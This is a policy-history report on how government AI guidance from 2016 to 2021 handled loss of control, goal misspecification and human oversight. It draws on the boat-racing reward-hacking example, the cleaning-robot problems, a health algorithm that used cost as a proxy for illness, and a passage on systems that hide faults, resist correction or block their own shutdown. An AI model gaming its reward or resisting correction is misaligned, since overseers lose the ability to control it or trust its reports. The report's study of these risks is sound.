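# Loss of control and misalignment in AI guidance written for governments, 2016 to 2021

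## The documents and the risks to look for in them

More governments took up artificial intelligence (AI) in the second half of the 2010s, and handbooks, reports, guidance and rules appeared for the officials who would buy, build or run the systems. Government offices wrote some of them, including the White House in 2016 and the Canadian and British governments in 2019. Others came from consultancies, think tanks, research institutes and international bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Alan Turing Institute wrote the handbook behind the British guide. The question here is whether these authors warned their readers that people might lose control of an AI system or give it the wrong goal, and what human oversight they asked for.

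Academics also wrote for officials. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) wrote *Government by Algorithm* as a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, and addressed it to agency administrators, judges, technologists and legislators. Misuraca and van Noordt (2020) wrote a similar report, *Artificial Intelligence in public services*, for the European Commission's research centre. Their account of what AI can do drew on 2017 reports by William Eggers and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte and by the Centre for Public Impact, a think tank. They also observed that most of the literature, including the OECD's work, advised governments to pursue quick wins before tackling structural problems.

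### What governments were running

Both surveys give a fair idea of the systems officials were dealing with. Between January and August 2019, Engstrom and colleagues searched public sources for uses of machine learning at 142 large US federal agencies outside the military and intelligence services. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns patterns from data. They found 157 uses at 64 of the agencies (45 per cent). Only a third were in full operation. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services was developing tools to predict health-care fraud, the housing department had a prototype chatbot for questions about rental assistance, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was refining its tracking of severe weather.

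Most of these uses were fairly ordinary prediction. Nearly 71 per cent relied on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on past cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new ones. The team's computer scientists rated 12 per cent of the uses as highly sophisticated, but found too little documentation to judge 61 per cent.

Misuraca and van Noordt collected 230 cases from the European Union, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Chatbots and digital assistants were the most common type, with 52 cases, compared with 37 for predictive analytics and simulation. The Zurich police had used software to forecast burglaries since 2012. In Denmark, a program helped triage emergency calls by analysing the audio for signs of cardiac arrest. Some systems did more than advise. In Warsaw, an algorithm scored applications for nursery places and assigned the children automatically.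 In February 2020, officials and experts at a workshop of AI Watch, the European Commission's monitoring service for AI, heard that most of the innovation was incremental or technical.

Misuraca and van Noordt covered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. They excluded general AI, which would match people across most tasks, and superintelligence, which would surpass them, as futuristic and impossible to study empirically. They mentioned that researchers were discussing how to keep a superintelligence from turning against human interests, but placed the idea mostly in science fiction. This boundary is sensible for an inventory of existing systems, but it may have led some readers to think that wrong goals and lost control are problems only for general AI, which the definitions of those terms do not support.

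### Control, goals and oversight

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term has no settled definition. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing reported that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI, and they built one from its ordinary meaning. By their definition, control is lost when a thing stops working according to its rules or to people's wishes, or when people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Neither case requires a superintelligence. For example, an agency that lets go the investigators who could do the job without its fraud-scoring tool will find the tool hard to switch off, even if it still works exactly as designed.

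Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its designers or users want. The worry is much older than the guidance. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with must be sure that the goal they give it is the one they actually want. His warning links misalignment to loss of control, since a wrong goal does the most damage when nobody can intervene.

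A common cause of misalignment is specification failure, which is harm that arises because the objective, target or reward that developers give a system does not capture what they wanted. Often they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they care about. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe a program that researchers trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain as much of a defined reward as it can. The reward was the game's score, which was a poor proxy for racing well. The boat went round in circles, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race. However, the researchers had not lost control of the program, because they could stop it whenever they liked.

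Human oversight means review, correction or veto by a person of what an AI system decides or does. The European Commission, presenting the 2019 ethics guidelines of its expert group on AI, lists three arrangements:

- With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision, as when a caseworker signs every refusal of a benefit.
- With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene.
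- With a human in command, a person decides whether and how the organisation uses the system at all.

These arrangements give people very different powers. The caseworker may have no say in whether the office keeps the tool, and the director who decides that may never look at a case. Even people who look at every case may simply follow the machine, which psychologists call automation bias, so evidence is needed to show whether oversight works.

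### What researchers had published by 2016

Anyone who sat down in 2017 to write guidance for officials could have consulted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, a research agenda from a team at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their subject was accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when developers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other mistakes in building a system. They set out five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

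- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
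- Distributional shift: the robot learned its methods in an office, and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses a cleaning robot to show how accidents can arise. If the robot knocks over a vase to clean faster, or disables its camera so that it sees no mess, its objective is wrong. When the robot must discard candy wrappers but keep lost phones, the designer may know what is wanted but be unable to check the robot's work often enough. Even with the right objective, the robot might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or use office cleaning methods that are dangerous on a factory floor, because it has too little experience or the wrong kind.

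Amodei and colleagues looked for general causes of bad objectives rather than blaming careless designers. One cause that bears directly on public administration is Goodhart's law, a rule from economics that a good measure stops being good once people make it a target. A cleaning robot's use of bleach might ordinarily rise and fall with the amount of cleaning it does. But if its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it can get just as much reward by pouring the bottle down the drain.

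They also wrote that a person can approve risky actions in advance, but that a system may take too many actions for anyone to check, or act too fast for anyone to judge. They pointed to recent research on how to keep an agent from blocking its own shutdown, which they called an interesting problem in its own right. Their review of related work covered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence and a 2015 open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, which 8,600 people had signed. These ideas were therefore already in print, and some had reached well beyond specialists.

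Other passages in the paper by Amodei and colleagues would have reassured an official. They thought that discussion of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative, and they preferred to focus on practical problems with existing techniques. They judged that systems which only make recommendations to people have relatively limited potential to cause harm, compared with systems that control industrial processes directly. They also thought that reward hacking might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the day, or that developers might correct it without much damage. They expected the problem to grow with reinforcement learning, more complex settings and greater autonomy. US agencies were mostly using other methods, and the breakdown of methods by Engstrom and colleagues has no separate heading for reinforcement learning. But a supervised model that predicts a bad proxy for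 the intended outcome can do harm through its recommendations alone, even if it has no autonomy.

### Cost as a proxy for illness

Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisers use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year, and government agencies develop and use similar ones. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product, with access to its inputs, scores and objective. They followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

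The software uses a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's costs for the next year. It does not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th, it asked their primary-care doctors to consider whether the programme would benefit them.

The software predicted its target, cost, well and with little difference between Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in spending per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, barriers to access, distrust and discrimination all play a part. Because of this gap, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile,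 Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

To measure the effect on selection, the team simulated a different list. They swapped a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would select automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used illnesses already on record, which a real predictor would have to estimate.

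Obermeyer and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to what a developer could do. They trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table shows who and what fell at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

| Target of the prediction | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
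| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the others' targets reasonably well, so a buyer who ran an ordinary accuracy test would have had little reason to object to cost as the target. Yet changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the group.

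Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but their review did little to correct the racial disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. When a simulation filled the same number of places at random within each band of the score, the share was 18.3 per cent, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 per cent. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found that, at a given score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company changed the score's target from cost to an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

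This software did what its makers had asked, and doctors saw its output, so nobody lost control of it. It was a specification failure. The tool mostly made recommendations, and Amodei and colleagues had seen relatively limited potential for harm in systems of that type, but on a national scale the harm was considerable.

Federal agencies faced the same difficulty with their own targets. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, had a model that flagged suspect accounts among more than 7,000 companies, using indicators such as corrected earnings statements and past enforcement actions. Past enforcement is a proxy for wrongdoing that reflects where investigators chose to look. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that the agency needed training data that reflected the truth and avoided "narrow feedback loops based on prior decisions".

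### Four questions for every document

These cases suggest four questions to put to any handbook, report or rule of the period.

1. Do its authors mention loss of control, or systems whose goals differ from those of the people who use them?
2. Do they describe specification failure, under any name?
3. What human oversight do they require, who carries it out, and what power does that person have?
4. Do they provide a way to stop the system?

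A document can do badly on the first question and well on the second. Authors who had never heard of misalignment might still have told officials to check that a prediction target measures what the programme is for. A buyer who followed that advice would have had grounds to question the cost proxy.

A call for "human oversight" that doesn't say who will oversee a system, or give them the power to overrule it, leaves an agency free to do nothing. Agencies can oversee an algorithm without reviewing every case. Engstrom and colleagues proposed that they set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide, so that officials could notice when the algorithm had gone wrong or when staff had come to defer to it too much. In its 2019 checklist, the European expert group asked developers whether they had ensured a "stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation" where needed, and whether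 it would abort the whole process, abort part of it or hand control to a person.

Searching the documents for key terms is an unreliable way to answer these questions. The health-care case has gone by several names. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote of "label choice" and "problem formulation". *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls it "label bias" and has users check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs; *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same term. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study of a method for spotting such targets in small samples of data, calls it "systematic label distortion". Gabriel and Ghazavi class biased public algorithms as "social value misalignment". An official's handbook might use none of these phrases and still explain the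 point well with a story about hospital waiting times. Searches can just as easily return irrelevant matches, because "control" also appears in "quality control" and "access control". Claiming that a document leaves something out therefore requires reading its full text for the idea as well as searching for the word.

Hindsight can also distort the comparison. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had separate headings for specification and for loss-of-control risk assessment. Authors in 2017 had no such list, so it would be unfair to criticize them for not using its terms.

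The documents are a selection, mostly in English. Governments also issue internal instructions that outsiders never see, and they publish in languages whose terms do not match the English ones. If Chinese had no established definition of loss of control for AI as late as 2025, a search for the phrase in Chinese guidance from 2018 would be weak evidence of whether its writers had thought of the problem.

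## The White House reports of 2016 and Japan's draft guidelines of 2017

In October 2016 the White House published two documents on AI together. The first, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch. The report surveyed the technology and ended with 23 recommendations, most of them to federal bodies. One of the council's subcommittees prepared it after five public workshops, including one in Pittsburgh on safety and control, and a call for comments that drew 161 responses.

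The second report, the council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set objectives for government-funded research. The Computing Community Consortium (2016), a group of US computing researchers, noted that month that the plan had received less press coverage than the first report. However, the plan discusses control in more detail.

### General AI and superintelligence

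The council saw a "broad chasm" between general AI and the narrow AI of the day. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were very unlikely to match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years.

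The council's own evidence did not justify so much confidence. It cited a survey of AI researchers in which half thought human-level general AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Someone who gives even odds for 2040 can hardly think arrival by 2036 very unlikely. The council replied that such predictions are highly uncertain, and it had grounds to. One review had found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. Another had examined 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI within the next 20 years. This record is a good reason to distrust predictions that general AI will arrive soon, but also to distrust a forecast that rules it out for 20 years.

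The council described how superintelligence might arise if an AI designed a more intelligent successor, which designed another, and so on until machines were far more intelligent than people. In what it called a dystopian vision of this process, people could neither understand nor control the machines, and might go extinct. The council linked this scenario to science fiction and to recent remarks by industry leaders. It contrasted the scenario with a more positive view, which it attributed to many researchers, of systems that work well as people's assistants and teammates. A footnote adds that explosive growth in intelligence may not be possible.

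### The argument that near-term measures suffice

The council then explained why these fears should not shape policy. Its argument has four steps:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the right policies if the fears are justified are almost exactly the right policies if they are not.
3. The best preparation for speculative risks is to tackle the less extreme ones already visible, such as those to security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
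4. Long-term concerns about superintelligence should therefore have little impact on current policy, although prudence calls for some attention to them.

It is sound to reason that a government need not work out how likely a danger is if the same course of action is best whether or not the danger is real. But the argument depends mainly on its second step.

The second step is true for much of what agencies do. An official who learns to ask whether a prediction target captures a programme's purpose is better prepared for both weak and powerful systems. Agencies also prepare for both by hiring engineers, testing systems before use and sharing data on near misses, which the council wanted for automated vehicles. The council never proposed ignoring the long term, since the third step includes research.

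However, some policies, such as restraint in research, make sense only if the fears are justified. When the White House later asked for advice on updating its research plan, *Recommendations to OSTP*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), urged caution over long-term research that could produce "general purpose" or "human-like" AI. In 2016 the council had recommended a steady increase in AI research, especially long-term, high-risk work. A government that took the fears seriously might still have paid for such work, but it would have had to ask which long-term research was safe to speed up.

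The argument also assumes that experience with current failures will help with future ones. Most safety practice relies on people seeing a fault and correcting it. That would be much less useful against a system that hid its faults or resisted correction, and an agency could spend years improving its privacy controls without learning anything about that problem. The council's answer was the research in its third step, and without it, near-term measures would not be enough even by the council's own reasoning.

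Then there is timing. The second step covers only the near to medium term, so somebody has to notice when that period is ending. The council saw this. It asked its subcommittee on machine learning to report regularly on milestones, the government to watch progress abroad, and industry to give notice when milestones were likely to be reached soon. Researchers at the workshops had suggested what to look for:

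- a robot that does the full range of routine housework as well as a person
- a single method that replaces several specialised ones
- progress in transfer learning, so that a model trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to write poetry in Russian.

The last of these looks modest now that large language models exist. But none of the three recommendations on monitoring specified what the government should do once a milestone was reached. The council also warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive, which would make progress harder to follow. The arrangement was also fragile, since the subcommittee's charter ran only from May 2016 to July 2017, according to slides from the HPC User Forum, a supercomputing group. A body of the same name helped to review the research plan in 2019, according to *National AI R&D Plan Update Introduces New Focus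 on Public-Private Collabs* (2019), a report by the trade news site MeriTalk.

### Safety and control

In a separate passage on safety and control in the first report, the council wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" unless practitioners can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable.

To show what could go wrong, the council reprinted the five problems of the cleaning robot from the paper by Amodei, who had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop, and colleagues. Reward hacking thus appeared in a White House report the same year the paper described it. The council summed up the five problems as a lack of common sense in machines. This description fits a robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet, but it fits reward hacking less well, because a robot that covers up a mess to earn its reward may be competent, and it is the reward that needs fixing.

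The council looked for remedies in safety engineering, which is used for aircraft, power plants and bridges. Engineers in these fields know how to check a design, manage risk, and build a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use. AI, by comparison, was often "as much art as science". The council described how engineering fields grow from a craft into a commercial trade and then into a mature profession with established theory. It recommended that AI and safety professionals work together to bring AI to that last stage.

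Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Pittsburgh workshop that because AI algorithms are so opaque, the most effective protection is to make a long list of bad outcomes and build specialised tests for each. The council gave the example of a photo-captioning model that had labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla", even though it had done well in tests on photos in general. Moore's method is practical, but it protects only against outcomes that someone has thought to list.

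### What agencies heard about control

The report discusses reward hacking and superintelligence, but an official who read only the parts on government decisions would have learned much less. The council sorted its concerns by type of use. It discussed AI that makes consequential decisions about people under justice, fairness and accountability, and AI that controls physical equipment under safety. It noted that the two are related at a technical level, but someone buying software to score benefit claims would naturally turn to the fairness pages, which do not mention reward hacking.

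Those pages do contain a similar example, which the council took from the researcher Moritz Hardt. Suppose a company trains a model to tell real names from false ones. People who invent names often choose fanciful ones, so the model may learn that a first name which appears only once in the data is probably fake. Members of a small ethnic group with distinctive first names will then be suspected more often, though nobody intended this and the data represent the population accurately. The example explains well how a model can learn a harmful rule, but it would not prompt an official to ask whether the model is predicting the right thing. The health software was predicting the wrong thing, because it used cost as a proxy for illness.

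Two recommendations dealt directly with such decisions. The first was that agencies using AI to make or support consequential decisions about individuals should take extra care that the systems are effective and fair, "based on evidence-based verification and validation". The second was that agencies funding such systems through grants to state and local governments should review the grant terms to ensure that the systems are sufficiently transparent and supported by evidence.

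According to the companion plan, verification establishes that a system meets its formal specification, and validation establishes that it meets the user's operational needs. An agency that took validation seriously could have caught the cost proxy, which met the specification but not the hospital's need. The recommendation was good advice for a reader who already knew all this, but it did not explain it.

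None of the 23 recommendations called for agencies to make sure that a person could overrule an AI system or switch it off. But the council reported on specific rules for human control elsewhere in government. A Federal Aviation Administration rule of August 2016 required a licensed operator to control a small commercial drone and keep it within direct line of sight. A Defense Department directive of 2012 required senior officials to approve any weapon that could select and engage targets by itself with lethal force, both before formal development and before the military fielded it.

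The nearest equivalent for decisions about citizens was an idea from the workshops. One speaker pointed out that agencies hold delegated authority because of their expertise, but that due process, oversight and limits on their remit constrain them. Some speakers wanted a similar theory for delegating decisions to machines. The council recorded the suggestion but did not make it a recommendation. Federal guidance on disengaging and monitoring AI systems came only between 2019 and 2021.

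### The research plan and its updates

A task force wrote the plan for different readers, the parts of government that fund science. It was led by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The task force stated that the plan did not set policy on the use of AI.

The fourth of the seven strategies in the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. Citing a 2015 Defense Department presentation, the task force listed four sources of difficulty. Designers cannot test every situation a system will meet. A system that keeps learning after deployment may become hard to predict. People respond to systems in varying ways, which can affect safety. The task force also listed "goal misspecification",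 in which the goals in the program may differ from those the programmer intended because human goals are difficult to translate into computer instructions. This is the same problem as specification failure, and the task force treated it as a problem for AI systems in general.

The task force also wrote that widely trusted systems tend to be "recoverable", meaning that users can regain control when they want to. It added that operators need training in a system's limits.

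A short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" then goes well beyond anything in the first report. It concerns systems that might one day make substantial changes to their own software, and it calls for four kinds of research:

- ways for a system to monitor itself, checking that its behaviour remains consistent with its designers' original goals
- confinement strategies, which keep a system from being released while people are still evaluating it
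- value learning, in which a system infers what its users value or intend
- value frameworks that provably resist self-modification, so that a system cannot rewrite its values along with its code.

The council's argument depended on this research. But the plan only set objectives for the government as a whole, and agencies could choose their own priorities within them, so none had to fund work on confinement or value learning.

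Three years later, the council's *National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) repeated the passages on goal misspecification and long-term safety word for word. In new text, the council asked for safety to be considered at every stage of a system's life, including operation and monitoring, and for methods of "containment" that keep pace with AI's capability. It also listed what agencies had started under the safety strategy since 2016, including guidance on automated vehicles, three research programmes on attacks against AI systems, and a general commitment by the Defense Department to lead in AI safety. None of the programmes concerned value learning or self-modifying systems. The council may have left some work out, but the list suggests that agencies had found security research easier to take up.

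The next revision came in May 2023. NITRD (2023), the federal programme that coordinates computing research, said that the new plan reused relevant text from the earlier two and that the 2019 strategies remained broadly valid. The safety strategy still changed a good deal. In the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), that strategy refers openly to "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", but it replaces the four research topics with a general remark that long-term risks are hard to quantify and need more research.

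The guidance from 2016 and 2019 treated goal misspecification as an ordinary difficulty of building AI. The 2023 safety strategy instead lists "specification gaming", in which a system learns to meet its numerical requirements without doing the task, as a long-term risk. This is odd because researchers had already found the problem in existing systems, such as the boat-racing program and the health software. An agency that took its priorities from the 2023 text could reasonably have concluded that the problem could wait.

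### Japan's draft guidelines

The Japanese government wanted to control AI through rules that developers would have to obey. *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (The Nation, April 2016) reported that the government would propose common international rules on AI research and development to the other G7 countries. According to the newspaper, some experts expected AI to surpass the human brain by 2045, and a growing number of people wanted safeguards to stop AI programs "running out of control and harming humans".

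The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* set out eight principles. Under the safety principle, developers were to take care that networked AI systems would not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties. The ministry took the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as its model. It also set up an expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society. According to a presentation by Tsuchiya (2018), the group's tasks included assessing the risks of networked AI in each sector of society and contributing to international guidelines.

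On 28 July 2017 the conference released a draft with nine principles, which the ministry announced in its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). By then the plan for binding rules had softened. The text was titled a draft "for International Discussions", and the OECD's entry on the *AI R&D Guidelines* describes it as a basis for talks at the G7 and the OECD about what to consider in AI research and development.

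One of the nine principles is controllability. The ministry's experts thus raised control with developers as a separate subject in a government text only nine months after the White House reports. How much the principle demanded is not clear from its name alone. A developer might make a system more controllable by fitting a shutdown mechanism, testing it in a closed laboratory or checking that its reward matches what people want, and each of these guards against a different failure.

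The conference dealt with the use of AI separately. According to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's summary, the *Conference toward AI Network Society's AI Utilization Guidelines* are for AI users, especially firms that provide AI services to others and businesses that use AI in their own work. The guidelines encourage users to recognise what proper use requires and to act on it voluntarily. A government department that runs an AI system could consider itself such a user, but it would have to work out which advice applied to a public authority.

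## Consultancy and think-tank reports for governments, 2017 to 2020

In 2017 the consultancy Deloitte published two companion reports on how much work AI could take over from American public employees. *AI-augmented government*, by Eggers, Schatsky and Viechnicki, described the technology and advised officials where to use it. *How much time and money can AI save government?*, by Viechnicki and Eggers, estimated the hours and dollars it could save. The OECD's primer for civil servants later repeated the estimate but made it seem much more certain than the original had.

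### How Deloitte calculated the savings

Viechnicki and Eggers started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database in which workers report how often they perform each task in their jobs. They converted the answers into hours by counting a yearly task as one hour a year, a weekly task as 52 and a daily task as 260, so in effect they assumed that most tasks take an hour each time. They multiplied the hours by the number of employees in each occupation, then scaled the totals down to 45 per cent for the federal civilian workforce and 25 per cent for the government of one Midwestern state. The federal total came to 4.3 billion hours a year, equivalent to 2.067 million people working 2,080 hours each.

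They then simulated what AI might do to each of 19,125 tasks:

1. If the occupation requires social intelligence, creative intelligence, or skill in perceiving and handling objects, the expected saving is zero.
2. Otherwise, the expected saving is an assumed percentage divided by the task's importance, on a scale of one to six. Past surveys suggested that employers automate unimportant tasks first, although the correlation was only 0.09.
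3. The simulation draws a change at random from a normal distribution around the expected saving. Its standard deviation, 0.63, reflects how much the time spent on 13,356 tasks had changed between surveys from 2003 to 2016.
4. The result is the average of ten runs.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the assumed percentage, for which Viechnicki and Eggers chose three values. The table gives the federal results.

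| Scenario | Assumed fall in task time | Hours freed per year | Share of all hours | Value in salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 96.7 million | 2.2% | $3.3 billion |
| Medium | 100% | 634 million | 14.6% | $21.6 billion |
| High | 200% | 1.2 billion | 27.9% | $41.1 billion |

Viechnicki and Eggers measured change in the time spent on a task against the average of the old and new times, so a fall can be as large as 200 per cent. A drop from three hours to one is a fall of 100 per cent, and a drop to zero is a fall of 200 per cent.

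The three values came from experience with automation, little of which was clearly AI. The medium value approximates the savings from robotic process automation, which is software that copies data between systems and fills in forms. Eggers and colleagues describe this software as "not a cognitive technology", where "cognitive technology" is their term for AI. The high value comes from a single project, in which Army researchers built an automated probe that tested silicon wafers 60 times faster than before. Viechnicki and Eggers used the probe's success as the starting point for their high value for routine federal work in general.

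The dollar figures are the salaries for the hours freed. Viechnicki and Eggers did not subtract the cost of the systems or the hours people would need to check the systems' work, although they warned that maintaining AI often takes a surprising amount of human labour. An agency that wants its staff to review an AI system's decisions has to use some of the time it saves for that review, and more if the review is careful.

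Viechnicki and Eggers considered the medium scenario realistic, with savings of 13 to 15 per cent within five to seven years. But in their introduction they wrote that AI could free 30 per cent of the government workforce's time, given enough investment and support. In the companion report, Eggers and colleagues left out the medium estimate and gave only the low and high totals.

### How the estimate spread

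Journalists quoted different ends of Deloitte's range. Flood's *AI to have huge impact on America's public sector, says Deloitte* (2017), written for British readers, opened with the maximum of $41 billion. In the United States, Route Fifty's *6 ways AI can improve how government works right now* (2017) gave the minimum of $3.3 billion. Public bodies also circulated the argument. The State Library of Queensland's *How artificial intelligence could transform government* (2017) reproduced Deloitte's text on a business blog. GSA's *Artificial Intelligence for Citizen Services Resources*, a resource list for American officials, linked to Deloitte's material with the note "not endorsed".

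The most consequential reuse was by Berryhill, Heang and colleagues (2019) in *Hello, World*, the OECD's primer. They wrote in the foreword that AI was expected to have the potential to free "nearly one-third of public servants' time" in just a few years. They later repeated the claim as something that "research shows", citing Viechnicki and Eggers. Neither passage mentions the low scenario, under which the federal saving would be about 2 per cent, or the condition that governments invest heavily. Viechnicki and Eggers had simulated the American federal workforce and one state, but the primer presents their result as a finding about public servants in general. The OECD's abstract for the primer repeats the claim without a source.

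The five to seven years in Deloitte's forecast ended between 2022 and 2024. In 2026 the OECD wrote that AI adoption in public administration had so far "been limited", although OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* counts 35 of 36 member countries with AI in at least one area of government. Slow adoption does not disprove the forecast, which depended on heavy investment. But an official who read only the OECD's version of the forecast and planned in 2019 to do without a third of the staff would have made a serious mistake.

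An inflated estimate affects control as well as budgets. Viechnicki and Eggers expected some policymakers to use AI to shrink the workforce, and others to use it to give employees better work. A department that cuts staff because of such an estimate may lose the people it would need to manage without the system.

### What Deloitte warned about

Eggers and colleagues give their three warnings in a box headed "Avoiding automation pitfalls": automated systems can absorb bias, they can lower workers' morale, and plans to redesign jobs may conflict with work rules and union agreements. The third is a danger to the project rather than to the public. The list omits privacy, even though the report describes streetlights in Jacksonville that track pedestrians and cameras in London that flag potential threats. As a general remedy, they recommend judging the business case for each technology separately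 and using it "thoughtfully and with care".

Loss of control comes up only in passing. Eggers and colleagues mention filmgoers who have nightmares about malevolent robots in their opening sentence, then turn to practical uses. Viechnicki and Eggers cite a 2016 talk by the neuroscientist Sam Harris, "Can we build AI without losing control over it?", and praise it as an exposition of the pessimistic view. The citation is in an endnote to a sentence about AI taking over office workers' tasks.

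Eggers and colleagues gave only one example relevant to specification failure, a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Black people were heavily over-represented among the defendants it wrongly labelled high-risk. Eggers and colleagues blamed racist assumptions in the program. They did not ask what the program was predicting, or whether records of reoffending, which depend on whom the police arrest, are a fair proxy for crime.

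However, they also reported a good test of a proxy, though they did not present it as one. To find the restaurants most likely to make people ill, the health district in Las Vegas tried a program that looked for Twitter users who complained of food poisoning and traced the restaurants they had visited. For three months, the program chose half of the inspections and the rest were random. Inspectors issued citations in 15 per cent of the visits that the program chose and 9 per cent of the random ones. Such a comparison lets an agency check whether its proxy tracks what it cares about, here unsafe kitchens, before relying on the proxy everywhere.

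Eggers and colleagues described the benefits less carefully. They wrote in the text that the method could prevent 9,000 cases of food poisoning a year if the city used it for every inspection, but the caption to a diagram on the next page describes the same 9,000 cases as a reduction that happened during the three-month study. The OECD later made a similar change to Deloitte's own estimate.

Eggers and colleagues offered managers four ways to automate a job: AI can relieve people of dull tasks, split the job with them, replace them or augment their skills. When AI augments, people remain "very much in the driver's seat", as when a doctor weighs a cancer treatment that a program has recommended. When AI splits a job, people do what is left over and "perhaps supervise the automated work". The report bases the choice between the four on whether the agency wants to cut costs or create more value,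 not on how much harm an error would do. It requires no one to review decisions and describes no way to stop a system. A later version of *AI-augmented government* changed the emphasis, saying that the approach "isn't about replacing humans", but this does not settle what power the remaining humans have.

Other advisers also focused on where AI was suitable. In August 2017 Hila Mehr, a fellow at Harvard's Ash Center, published a paper on AI for citizen services. Route Fifty's *AI strategies for improving citizen services* (2017) lists the six kinds of problem for which Mehr recommended AI, including shortages of experts, predictable situations and large datasets. Mehr was more cautious than Deloitte about what AI could fix. According to Federal Times' *Feds shouldn't use AI just because it's cool* (2017), Mehr warned in the paper that AI would not solve systemic problems in government and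 might worsen problems with service delivery, privacy and ethics.

*What Is the Relationship between Trust and AI?* describes a 2019 Boston Consulting Group survey of more than 14,000 internet users around the world. Respondents were most supportive of using AI to manage traffic, predict when infrastructure needs maintenance, and provide customer service. A majority did not support using it for sensitive decisions in the justice system, such as sentencing recommendations and parole. A government that followed these preferences would keep a human in command by ruling out AI for some decisions.

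### The IBM Center roundtables

The IBM Center for The Business of Government is a research centre, funded by IBM, that studies public management. In 2018 it began publishing a series on AI with the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal civil service. The first report, *The Future Has Begun*, presented four cases of agencies using AI. The two that followed in 2019 drew on interviews and on roundtables with officials and experts.

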